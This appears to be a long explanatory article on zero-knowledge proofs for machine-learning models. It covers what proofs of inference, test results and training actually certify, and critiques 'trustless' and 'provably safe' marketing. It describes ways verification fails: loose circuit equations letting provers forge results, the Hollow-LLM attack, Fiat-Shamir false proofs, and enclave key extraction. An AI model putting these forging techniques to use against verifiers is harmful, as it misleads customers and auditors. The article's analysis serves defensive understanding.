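# Claims that cryptographic proofs make AI safe, trustless or auditable, and what the proofs certify

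## What a zero-knowledge proof about a model says

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML, applies these proofs to computations with machine-learning models. The prover is usually the model's provider, and the verifier may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

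Startups, blockchain projects and some policy writers claim that zero-knowledge proofs make AI "provably safe", "trustless" or "auditable". A proof certifies a narrow statement, and whether any of these words fits depends on exactly what that statement is.

A customer who sends a question to a model on someone else's computer cannot see how the provider produced the answer. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), an early paper that proved the output of a realistic image classifier, considers providers who are "malicious, lazy, or buggy". The simplest remedy would be to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because users could then rerun the computation themselves, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out. Companies that sell access to proprietary models will not do that. A zkML proof lets the customer check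 the computation while the weights stay secret.

### The statement

Running a trained model on an input is called inference, and the statement at the centre of a proof of inference is this:

> I know weights W and randomness r such that C = Commit(W; r) and y = M_W(x).

M is the model's architecture, which specifies the multiplications, additions and other operations to perform, and M_W is that architecture with the weights W filled in. The input is x and the output is y. C is a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that the provider publishes beforehand. The randomness r is used only to compute the fingerprint and is unrelated to the randomness in a chatbot's choice of words.

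The verifier sees M, C, x and y, while the prover keeps W, r and every intermediate result of the computation secret. Kang and colleagues also describe proofs with public weights and a hidden input, and proofs that hide both. In these proofs, a published fingerprint stands in for whatever is hidden.

A commitment, as usually defined, must be hiding, so that C reveals nothing about W, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that fits the same C (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). Hiding requires the randomness r. If a model had only four weights, each a whole number from −10 to 10, there would be 194,481 possible models, and without r anyone could compute all their fingerprints and see which one matched C.

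A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover's proof passes. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past the verifier. The soundness error of *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a recent system for proving the output of language models, is 2^-103, or about one in 10^31. A cheater can retry, and the bound grows with each attempt, but after 2^60 attempts it would still be about one in nine trillion. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

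The words "I know" in the statement matter because proving only that a suitable W exists would mean very little. A fingerprint is much shorter than the weights, so in principle a great many sets of weights share any given C. Proof systems for models therefore aim for knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes must hold weights that fit the statement. Binding then ensures that these are the weights the provider committed to.

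### A loan model, step by step

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 and approves any score above 5. An applicant with an income of 4 units and one missed payment scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, so the lender approves the loan. To attach a proof, the lender must fix the architecture, convert the model to integer arithmetic, commit to the weights, run the model and generate the proof. The applicant then verifies it.

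The architecture multiplies three inputs by three weights, adds the products and a fourth weight, and approves the applicant if the total exceeds 5. The third input is a flag, 1 for applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else. This lender gives it a weight of zero, so the four weights are 2, −3, 0 and 1. The architecture, including the threshold, is public and goes into the verifier's checking program.

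Conversion to integers is easy for the loan model but awkward for real ones. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which uses rounded decimals. Kang and colleagues stored each weight as an 8-bit integer with a scale factor and replaced the scale factor with a fraction of two integers, which slightly reduced accuracy. Solberg gives a deeper reason to convert language models. Floating-point results shift with the hardware routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions, and one changed word alters everything after it, so there is no single correct y to prove. Solberg therefore defines an exact integer version of the model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, matched that of the 16-bit original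 at 86.3 percent of positions. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals, so the versions often differ in wording but much less in answers.

After this step, the proof is about M_W, the integer model, so a provider who serves the floating-point original has only proved something about a close approximation of it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to such surrogates for this reason and proposes checking the original computation block by block, within a tolerance for rounding. This guarantee is weaker, because Song's proof certifies only that the share of bad computation stays below a public threshold. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category and still pass. Song argues that realistic forms of cheating exceed the threshold, but that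 is a claim about how providers behave and needs to be measured for each model. Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself and report the loss of accuracy. Both papers are single-author preprints, but the tradeoff they describe between accuracy and the strength of the proof is real.

The lender commits to the weights by publishing C, then runs the model. The run produces the score, 6, and a record of the intermediate values 8, −3, 0 and 1.

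To generate the proof, the lender's software turns the run into equations over a finite field, meaning whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, here 1009. A multiplication a × b = c becomes a·b − c = 0. Because "above 5" is not an equation, the prover shows that the score minus 6 appears in a public table of the numbers 0 to 99. A score of 6 gives 0, which is in the table, but a score of 2 gives −4, which wraps around to 1005 and is not. If the table ran up to 1008, every score would pass. Much of Solberg's paper sets bounds to rule out errors of this type, because an equation that holds only after wrapping around lets a prover alter the computation unnoticed.

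A large model produces far too many equations to check one at a time. Many provers rely on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). For an applicant who lives in the district, the loan score is the sum of four products, the weights (2, −3, 0, 1) times the inputs (4, 1, 1, 1), so two rounds are enough. The weights go in a two-by-two grid, with 2 and −3 in row 0 and 0 and 1 in row 1, and the inputs go in a second grid in the same order. Each grid is then extended to a function of a row variable X and a column variable Y that is linear in each variable and equals the grid's entries when X and Y are 0 or 1.

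- In round one the prover sends the polynomial g(X) = 6X² − 10X + 5, which adds up the products along row X. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 1 = 6, the claimed score, and picks a random number, say X = 3. Since g(3) = 29, the claim to check is now 29.
- In round two the prover sends h(Y) = 78Y² − 89Y + 20. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 20 + 9 = 29 and picks, say, Y = 2, where h(2) = 154.
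- At the point (3, 2) the weight function times the input function should therefore equal 154. The verifier works out the input function from the public input and gets 7. The prover opens the commitment at this one point and shows that the weight function equals 22. Since 22 × 7 = 154, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed a score of 2 for the same weights would have to send a different polynomial in round one, and two different quadratics agree on at most two of the 1009 points. Over both rounds, the chance that the false claim goes undetected is at most 4 in 1009. Real systems pick their random numbers from larger fields, with about 2^124 elements for these rounds in Sable. They also replace the verifier's random picks with hashes of the messages so far, so the exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later.

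The toy proof is sound, but it reveals the whole model. The three coefficients of g and the opened value 22 give the applicant four equations, enough to solve for the four weights. Zero-knowledge systems mask these messages with extra randomness, but a proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge, even if it is called "zkML". Sable does not mask its messages. Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight of the model from about 19,000 Sable proofs, and so restricts Sable to models whose weights are already public.

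### Two models, two valid proofs

A second lender's model is the same except that it subtracts 4 for applicants from that district. The architecture is unchanged, but the weights are 2, −3, −4 and 1, so this lender publishes a different commitment. The same applicant scores 8 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 2, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender can prove this result in the same way as before, using the fact that 5 − 2 = 3 is in the table to show that the score does not exceed 5.

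The two proofs are equally valid. Neither shows whether a lender should penalise a district, because that question is not part of the statement being proved. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the refused applicant does not learn from it that the penalty exists. She might still discover it by submitting the same figures with and without the flag and comparing the results, because zero knowledge does not hide what the outputs reveal.

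The proof is still useful because it prevents the first lender from publishing the commitment to the even-handed model and then quietly running the other one on applicants from the district. To do that, the lender would have to find a second set of weights for the same C or pass off a false proof, and the cryptography makes both infeasible. Model substitution, serving a different model from the one named, is the fraud that a proof of inference addresses most directly.

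A zero-knowledge proof ties an output to the weights the provider committed to, not to an outside reference model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) emphasizes this limit and shows that a provider can produce valid proofs for a large declared model while doing only the work of a much smaller one.

For a language model, the statement has to include more. In Sable, the public part contains the commitment, the prompt, the generated tokens, a decoding policy (how random the word choices may be, the maximum length, and which tokens end a reply) and a random number that the client supplies. The client's number helps determine the seed for the model's word choices, so the provider cannot simply pick a seed that leads to a convenient answer. Without the stopping rule, every beginning of a correct reply would also count as correct, and a provider could cut answers short to save money.

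According to Solberg, FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, checks a single token under its default policy, does not check random sampling, and accepts a truncated reply as a shorter reply. However, it does hide the weights, which Sable cannot do. This description comes from a rival, but it shows how much two proofs of inference can differ in what they certify.

### Inference, tests and training

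*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies proofs by the stage of machine learning they cover. A proof of inference certifies that the specified model produces a given output on a given input. A proof of a test result certifies that a reported figure, such as accuracy, is the result of running the committed model on a declared dataset under a declared procedure. A proof of training certifies that the weights are the result of running a declared training procedure on committed data.

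In practice, papers use these labels more loosely than the survey does. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the proof certifies only that the released weights reach a claimed value on a set of evaluation texts. The public part of its statement consists of the architecture, the objective, the evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and the claimed value. The statement includes no step of the training, so the proof is much closer to a test result than to a record of how anyone trained the model, and it doesn't show what data went into the model.

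### Five statements of rising strength

People who call a model "verified" may mean one of several things. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest, using the loan model as the example.

| Statement | For the lender | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| This output came from the committed model. | The model behind C approved the input (4, 1). | A proof of inference. |
| The committed model is the one the tester examined. | C belongs to the model that the regulator's tester saw. | A signature or registry entry that ties C to the test. A proof of inference cannot do this alone. |
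| The model scored s on this dataset. | It decided 940 of these 1,000 old applications correctly. | A proof of a test result. |
| The model has a certain property on every input in a set. | The district never changes the decision for any income from 0 to 10 and up to 5 missed payments. | Formal verification, if someone can write the property as mathematics and the model is simple enough. |
| The model is safe in use. | Lending with it does no unjustified harm. | No proof. Testing, monitoring and judgement give evidence for it. |

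Enclaves and optimistic verification can also support the first statement, on different assumptions about whom to trust. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that signs a report of the code it ran. Optimistic verification accepts a result unless someone recomputes and disputes it.

The second statement depends on institutions as well as cryptography, because someone besides the provider has to say which C is the right one. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar checks a model's declared structure, fixes the commitment and publishes an identifier before any customer sends a request. Luck and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for an insurer that decides claims with a secret model. An auditor approves the commitment, possibly by signing it, and each customer then receives a proof that the decision came from the committed model.

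For the third statement, the proof covers the whole test. In Luck and colleagues' version, the model's error rate, meaning the share of examples in the audit dataset that it gets wrong, must not exceed a public limit t. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes an earlier system, ezDPS, that lets a server prove a committed model reaches a minimum accuracy on public datasets without revealing the model's parameters. Such a result holds only for the data tested. Suppose every applicant from the district in the test data had no missed payments and an income of either 1 or 7. The first lender's model gives them scores of 3 and 15, and the second lender's gives −1 and 11. Both refuse the poorer applicants and approve the richer ones, so the two models receive the same certificate, and both certificates are true. A provider who knows the test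 data in advance can exploit this limitation.

Only the fourth statement distinguishes the two lenders for certain. A computer can try all 66 combinations of income from 0 to 10 and missed payments from 0 to 5. In 11 of these, including (4, 1), the second lender's decision depends on the district. The first lender's model doesn't need this search, because a flag with a weight of zero cannot affect the score. That argument is a small example of formal verification, since it reasons from the weights to every input the specification covers. The first lender could also make the argument in zero knowledge by adding one equation to the statement: I know W and r such that C = Commit(W; r) and the third weight is 0. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore certify a property of all inputs if someone has first reduced the property to a condition on the weights that a computer can check. Finding such a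 condition is hard for a network with billions of weights, in which no single number represents the district, and the proof system does not help with it.

None of the statements in these rows implies another. A valid proof of the third does not establish the first, since a model can score well on the test while the provider answers customers with a different model.

The first four statements concern fixed objects (weights, inputs, outputs, a dataset, a signature) and can be written down exactly. The fifth, about whether lending with the model does unjustified harm, also depends on whether applicants report their incomes honestly, how staff treat a refusal, what happens to borrowers when interest rates rise, and what counts as unjustified. Nobody has an equation for that, so a prover cannot prove it.

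## "Trustless": what still has to be trusted

The word "trustless" came to AI from blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together, and a smart contract is a program that all of them run, so that no single operator can falsify its result. Running a large language model on every computer would take far too much computation, so a contract that uses a model's answer has to get it from someone outside the network. People who work on blockchains call this arrangement trustless if the contract can use the answer without anyone having to trust whoever computed it.

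For some people, "trustless" is also an ideal. In November 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published *The Trustless Manifesto* with Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner. Blockworks, in *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles*, described it as a call for systems that "rely on math and consensus, not on people or platforms". A reader with that ideal in mind may expect "trustless AI" to leave nothing to trust.

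### The narrow meaning and the wide one

Kang and colleagues used "trustless" in a limited sense in the title of their 2022 paper. A valid proof protects the customer against malicious, lazy or buggy providers, but only under assumptions that the paper lists. Two are mathematical assumptions that nobody can feasibly compute the order of a random element in certain groups (a problem related to the security of RSA encryption) or find two inputs with the same hash. The paper also assumes that the prover and verifier interact only through the proofs, which excludes leaks by other routes, such as timing.

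Selling access to a model requires further assumptions. In the paper's protocol, the provider commits to a model, the customer commits to a test set, and both put money in escrow. The customer then reveals the test set, and the provider must prove that the model reaches the agreed accuracy or lose its deposit. This works only if the escrow service runs automatically and both sides are economically rational. Kang and colleagues also assume at first that nobody will miss a deadline or deliberately lose money to hurt the other side, and they explain in an appendix how to relax both assumptions. Luck and colleagues, whose own paper is about certification schemes that fail, reviewed this one and found its core design right.

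Marketing pages tend to use the word "trustless" without listing the assumptions behind it. In *Verifiable AI vs Trusted AI*, Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to smart contracts, promises "trustless execution" and adds that verifiable AI "ensures that outputs are accurate". A proof of inference does not ensure accuracy, since an inaccurate model can produce inaccurate outputs with valid proofs. Chainlink also tells readers that they can verify an output without auditing the hardware, but it lists enclaves among the methods, and an enclave's guarantee comes from the hardware. Chainlink published the page with a disclaimer that a language model generated all or a substantial part of the text, which may explain these errors.

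Other firms apply the word to whole AI agents, which carry out tasks and make payments on their own. Monad, a blockchain project, advertises "trustless agent-to-agent interactions without any central entity". Oasis, which sells enclave-based computing, offers "truly trustless agents", on the grounds that users trust the code instead of the developer. Both were promoting support for the same Ethereum standard.

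### ERC-8004, "Trustless Agents"

That standard is *ERC-8004*, "Trustless Agents" (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed common interface for applications on Ethereum. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire each other "without pre-existing trust". The first draft, from August 2025, offered three ways to earn trust: feedback from clients, checks by validators who stake money and rerun the work, and reports from enclaves. It left out zero-knowledge proofs of models, and a participant in the forum discussion pointed out that these already worked for smaller models. A later draft on Ethereum's site includes them.

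The standard consists of three registries, smart contracts that store records. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry holds scores from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks. The agent's owner or operator sends a request that names a validator and points to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a number from 0 to 100, which the registry stores. The draft lists several possible validators, including a program that checks a zkML proof, a group that reruns the job, an enclave service, and "trusted judges".

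The registry records a verdict, but readers have to decide what it is worth. Two agents could each show a score of 100, one because a program checked a proof and the other because a friend of the owner typed the number. Under security considerations, the drafters write that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". They add that fake reviewers can still inflate an agent's reputation, and they leave the penalties for bad validators to whoever runs the validation. Under the first draft, users also had to check that an agent's web domain belonged to the agent.

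Critics objected to the title of ERC-8004. One forum participant saw "a lot of overreach in the framing" and proposed calling the standard a registry for service endpoints (the web addresses where services can be reached) and trust metadata. QuickNode, which sells blockchain infrastructure and has an interest in the standard's success, acknowledges that "trustless" attracts over-broad claims and says that ERC-8004 does not verify an agent's outputs. In its reading, the trustless part is the blockchain record, which nobody can alter unnoticed, while the agent itself may run on servers rented from a single company. CryptoSlate similarly wrote that the standard proves that a description belongs to an agent's token, but not that the service behind it is safe or honest.

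ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all its identity and reputation records on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026 and counted about 173,000 registered agents. Only 3, 4 and 15 percent of the agents on the three chains had a valid description file and at least one working endpoint, roughly 12,000 in all. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as probable fakes acting in coordination, and concluded that the registry as deployed "cannot function as a trust signal".

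The Validation Registry, where zkML proofs would go, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks during the study. The drafters had always meant security to rise with the value at risk, from client reviews for ordering a pizza to cryptographic checks for a medical diagnosis. That is a sensible design, but in May 2026 only the client reviews existed.

### What the verifier still relies on

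Even if the validation tier existed and a proof backed every answer, an applicant who checks a proof from one of the lenders in the previous section would still rely on the following.

- The published commitment belongs to the right model. The lender that penalises a district could publish the fingerprint of its own model under the name of the even-handed one, and every proof would pass.
- The circuit encodes the intended model. The circuit is the full set of equations that the prover has to satisfy. If its programmer left out the comparison with the threshold of 5, the lender could prove an approval or a refusal as it liked.
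- The software has no soundness bug. A checking program that skips one of its steps may accept a forged proof even when the equations are correct.
- The cryptographic assumptions hold. If someone learned how to find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, the commitment would no longer fix the model.
- The input is genuine. An applicant who hides two missed payments receives a valid proof of a decision about somebody who does not exist.

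Readers easily overestimate what a commitment shows. Gong and colleagues quote the glossaries of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, and CoinGecko, a market-data site, both of which describe proofs for language models as certifying details such as the model's size. The proof fixes the declared architecture, but their attack shows that it does not fix the amount of work done. ERC-8004 ties an agent to a model even more loosely. The description file's listed fields cover a name, a description, an image, service addresses and supported trust methods, but no commitment to a model. An owner could add one as optional metadata. Without it, a client can know exactly which agent it is dealing with but not which model will answer.

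Showing that an input is genuine takes separate tools. Contributors to the forum discussion distinguish zkML, which shows that a computation ran, from zkTLS, which shows that data came from a particular web service. Even zkTLS only identifies the sender, and a real server can send a wrong price. In May 2026 Tiago Merlini Ferrão posted a draft companion to *ERC-8004* under which an agent would declare every blockchain source it reads, since agents use such data in their reasoning. Clients could then see which sources to check, but somebody would still have to judge them.

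### Equations that allow too much

Mistakes in circuits are easy to make because a circuit only checks numbers that the prover supplies, rather than calculating them itself. If the circuit's equations don't fully determine a number, a dishonest prover can choose its value.

Rounding shows the difficulty, and a model converted to integers rounds constantly. Suppose a layer produces 37 and the model must divide by 10 and round down to get 3. Division is awkward in a circuit, so the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 37 = 10q + r. The correct answer, q = 3 and r = 7, passes, but so does q = 0 and r = 37. The programmer therefore adds a rule that r must lie between 0 and 9. Wrong answers can still pass because the numbers wrap around, at 1009 in the previous section's example. With q = 710 and r = 0, 10q is 7100, which is seven times 1009 plus 37, so the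 equation holds and the prover can give 710 as the result instead of 3. Requiring q to lie between 0 and 99 as well leaves only the correct answer.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes how two compilers, ezkl and zkml, add range checks when they turn a trained model into a circuit. The zkml compiler repeats the checks wherever it uses an operation, while ezkl shares them across the circuit. Each check adds computation to the proof, so developers have a reason to remove some, and the paper is about removing only the redundant ones. A developer who removes a check that is needed gets a faster prover, and every honest proof is still accepted, so ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake.

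*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) has the best count of vulnerabilities in SNARKs, the short, non-interactive proofs that many zkML systems use. It covers 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly in security audits. Of these, 124 threatened soundness, 14 could make a system reject true statements, and 3 could leak secrets. The circuits accounted for 99, and in 95 of those the equations were too loose. The most common cause, with 34 cases, was translating ordinary program logic into equations incorrectly. Another 25 came from missing conditions on inputs. The other 42 vulnerabilities were in the compilers, the proof systems and the applications around them.

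These figures count reported bugs, so they do not give a rate of failure, and many of the reports did not include a working exploit. When the survey appeared in early 2024, nobody had publicly reported a malicious attack through such a bug. However, Chaliasos and colleagues note that an attack can be hard to detect when the proof hides its inputs.

More recent work has kept finding flaws. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether four toolchains for writing circuits would accept false intermediate values. It reports 13 bugs, seven of them affecting soundness, and developers have fixed six of those seven. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) covers zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly on a simulated processor, so developers don't have to write circuits by hand. It reports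 14 previously unknown soundness flaws in zkVMs in production that secure billions of dollars. The maintainers confirmed and patched all of them.

None of these studies shows that anyone has forged a proof about an AI model. They concern general-purpose tools, which zkML projects often build on. Kang and colleagues used an existing proof system partly to inherit its security, but that means inheriting its bugs too. A patch protects only later proofs, so anyone holding a proof that an unpatched verifier accepted has to check it again with the patched one or settle for less certainty than it seemed to offer.

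### Hashes in place of a verifier

The weakest theoretical point in many systems is the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages. The security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which this substitution fails, but all of them had been designed to fail.

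Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, broke a standard proof protocol that people use, based on earlier work by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Whatever hash function the designers choose, the three researchers can construct a circuit that lets them produce an accepted proof of a false statement. Given any circuit and any desired output, they can also write a second circuit that computes the same function and for which they can prove that output, true or not. So knowing what a circuit computes is not enough, and any guarantee must depend on how the circuit is written. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the equations, provided that the attacker controls the program. He also proved that these systems can be repaired by deriving the first hash from the generated equations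 instead of from the program.

*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, calls the new cases "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and considers an attack on natural ones a completely different matter. It also accepts that the result rules out any general security proof for the transform. In zkML, an attacker of this type has to get a specially written circuit into use, so the danger depends on who writes the circuit. A bank has little room to plant anything if its regulator compiles the circuit from a published architecture, but if the bank supplies the circuit, checking that it computes the right function does not protect customers.

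### A proof about the proof software

One remedy for bugs is to prove mathematically that the proof software is correct, with a computer checking each step. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had done this for the core of SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and claimed to have covered 62 processor instructions. Cody Gunton of the Ethereum Foundation examined the claim line by line in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026), which shows clearly what a machine-checked proof depends on.

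A typical theorem concerns ADD, the instruction that adds two numbers. It shows that SP1 and the official specification of the processor reach the same state after a step, provided that the row of the prover's table satisfies all the equations, the row stands for a real step and not padding, and its entries match the state of the machine before the step. The theorem assumes these conditions and does not prove them, and Gunton points out that such hypotheses have to be trusted.

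To rely on the Lean proofs about SP1, a reader has to trust Lean itself, the official specification, the tools that copied SP1's equations and that specification into Lean, and four statements that the Lean code includes without proof, one of which is that an optional memory-protection feature is switched off. Each theorem covers a single step of a single instruction. The proofs assume that the machinery joining these steps into a whole run works correctly, including that memory stays consistent. Succinct, which develops SP1, has disclosed most of this.

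Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions: 40 of the 41 for arithmetic and logic, 7 of the 10 for jumps and similar operations, and 4 of the 11 for memory. One of the others had a theorem that required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. No entry can be both, so Lean accepted the theorem although it proved nothing. Four of the theorems about loading data from memory compared SP1 with the wrong operation. Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks found these mistakes by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and ask whether each was reasonable.

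Before that, an ordinary test suite had exposed a real fault in SP1. It left out one step of a jump instruction, so its prover crashed on some valid programs. The formal proof could not catch this because one of its hypotheses excluded those programs. The fault did little damage, since it blocked true proofs but let no false ones through, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. The faulty theorem also turned out to be about an instruction that SP1 had implemented correctly. The effort still raised confidence in most of the instructions, and the published Lean code made it possible to list the gaps exactly. But anyone who read only the announcement would have believed in eleven proofs that did not exist in the form claimed.

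### Enclaves and challengers under the same label

Chainlink's page lists zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves and optimistic verification as forms of "verifiable AI". The last two need less computation, and each requires a different type of trust.

With optimistic verification, the customer trusts that at least one honest challenger is watching, has the model and can reproduce the result exactly before the dispute period ends. This fits badly with secret weights, because challengers need the weights to rerun the model. The provider must also stand to lose enough money to deter cheating. Suppose a provider saves an amount g by faking a reply, challengers recompute a fraction p of replies, and a provider who is caught loses a deposit S. Faking then pays on average (1 − p)g − pS, so the deposit has to exceed g(1 − p)/p. If challengers check one reply in a hundred and a fake saves one dollar, the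 deposit must exceed 99 dollars. If they check none, no deposit is large enough, and challengers whose only income comes from catching cheats have little reason to keep checking once the cheating stops. ERC-8004 allows this method as "stake-secured re-execution" but leaves the size of the stake and the penalties to others.

Enclaves require trust in the chip maker, but sales pitches can leave this out. 0G (2026), a company that runs a blockchain-based network for AI, announced in March that its "Sealed Inference" makes unauthorised access to users' data "physically impossible at the hardware level" and "replaces trust with mathematics". Independent operators run the network's machines, which use Intel's enclave technology, TDX, and Nvidia graphics processors in a protected mode. When a machine starts, it creates a signing key inside the enclave, which it then uses to sign every answer. Reports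 from the processors tie the key to genuine hardware. 0G says optimistic verification and zkML are still in development.

The signature can be checked mathematically, but the claim that the key never leaves the enclave depends on the hardware, and researchers had published evidence against it by the time of the announcement. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD servers that requires less than $1,000 of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the team had extracted secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such keys, according to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also compromise Nvidia's protected mode and run AI workloads without enclave protection. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap,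 had come out weeks earlier.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel (2025) responded to the new research that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. That may be reasonable in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, but it matters a great deal in a network of independent operators, where the person with physical access is the machine's owner, whom 0G specifically says its system shuts out. Nobody has reported such an attack on 0G, and it would take skill and effort. The enclave therefore makes snooping much harder for the operator, which is a useful protection. 0G says that many rival networks pass users' prompts to operators in plain text, and if so, its customers are better off with the enclave.

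### When less trust is a gain

That comparison contains the best defence of "trustless". Every security system rests on assumptions, and what matters is who could exploit the ones that remain. A provider may have a reason to cheat on any request and can do so unseen. A published circuit and an open-source verifier are the same for every customer, so one competent review serves them all, while an audit of a provider's conduct last month is weak evidence of how it produces an answer today. Kang and colleagues' proofs are files that anyone can check later, so an arbitrator can also settle a dispute without having watched the computation.

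The defence is sound when somebody other than the prover controls what still has to be trusted. A loan applicant gains a lot if a regulator fixes the commitment, outsiders have examined the circuit, and a third party supplies the checking program. If the lender chose the commitment, wrote the circuit and supplied the program, she still has to trust the lender.

A dishonest employee can falsify some answers and may leave traces, but a soundness bug lets whoever finds it first forge any number of proofs that look exactly like real ones. Chaliasos and colleagues report that some blockchain systems that rely on proofs for their security let only authorised parties submit them, at least for a time, in case the software has a flaw. Those systems therefore still depend on trusting the provers. An AI provider could also guard against such flaws by keeping logs and occasionally recomputing answers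 by another method.

The value of a technical guarantee also depends on what protection the customer already has. A bank has a regulator, a reputation and assets that a court can seize, and a proof adds one useful fact to that protection. An anonymous machine in a decentralised network offers the customer none of these, so almost any technical guarantee is an improvement. Enclaves, however, protect best in the data centres of large cloud companies, whose customers already have contracts and courts, and least against an unknown operator who keeps the machine at home.

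## "Provably safe": correct execution and safe behaviour

"Provably safe" is a claim that the AI itself will not cause harm, while "trustless" is about whom a customer has to rely on. Companies that make proofs of inference have come close to promising such safety, in wording that ranges from careful to extravagant.

Modulus Labs, a startup that Daniel Shorr founded with Ryan Cao and Nick Cosby, is an early example. Weiss's *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (2023), an article in Fortune, quotes a note Shorr wrote to himself in August 2022 after seeing a picture made by the image generator Stable Diffusion: "Cryptography is the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable." The startup's work at the time was much narrower. It was developing proofs for AI Arena, a video game in which players train AI fighters and winners earn cryptocurrency. The proofs were meant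 to show that the fighter in a bout is the one the player trained.

"Accountable" is easier to defend than "safe", because a proof helps establish which algorithm made a decision. But courts, inspectors and published records also hold people to account, and others Weiss interviewed made more modest claims for cryptography. Jason Morton, a mathematician with his own zkML startup, said the technique proves that the model people think is running is the one that is running. Daniel Kang, the lead author of the 2022 paper on trustless inference, said the proofs were no panacea. But even Kang overstated the case when he discussed his proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm, whose code Twitter had published without the weights. He said auditors could now tell with certainty that Twitter "did the right thing". The proof let them tell that Twitter had run the ranking model it had committed to, but not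 whether the rankings were good for the people who read them.

Lagrange, which makes a zkML system called DeepProve, goes much further. Its documentation calls DeepProve "humanity's safeguard against deceptive or misaligned AI systems". Another page, Lagrange's *DeepProve*, lists "Prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior" as a benefit. The same page lists two things that a proof shows: the system used the expected model, and it computed the result accurately. The podcast Epicenter titled its interview with the company's founder, Ismael Hishon-Rezaizadeh, "ZK-Proving AI Alignment". The summary of Epicenter's *Lagrange* suggests that cryptographic verification could solve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. These are the podcast's words, but they agree with the company's documentation. In a later episode, Epicenter's *Solving The AI Black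 Box*, Hishon-Rezaizadeh argued for using proofs in autonomous drone swarms.

Inference Labs published a white paper in 2025 on AI at airports. Entrepreneur Middle East's *What Happens When AI at Airports Fails?* reports that the company's proofs would replace "just trust us" with proof "that the model made the right call". That wording is the magazine's, but in September 2025 the company's own *Media Room* introduced a method for proving large models in slices as "our framework for unbreakable AI". Its technical description is more modest. According to Inference Labs' *Inference Network*, a proof attests which model produced an output, that nobody fabricated or tampered with the computation, and that the weights and inputs stay private. Such a proof does not show that the output was correct, so an airport would need other evidence for that.

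### The missing premise

The reasoning that takes a reader from the technical description to the slogan has three steps:

1. This output came from the committed model, and the provider computed it correctly.
2. The committed model behaves safely.
3. Therefore this output is safe.

The conclusion that a system is safe needs the premise that the committed model behaves safely, which a proof of inference doesn't address. DeepProve's documentation comes closest to stating this premise when it refers to the "expected, verified model". If "verified" means that somebody examined the model and found it safe, they did so by other means, before any proof existed.

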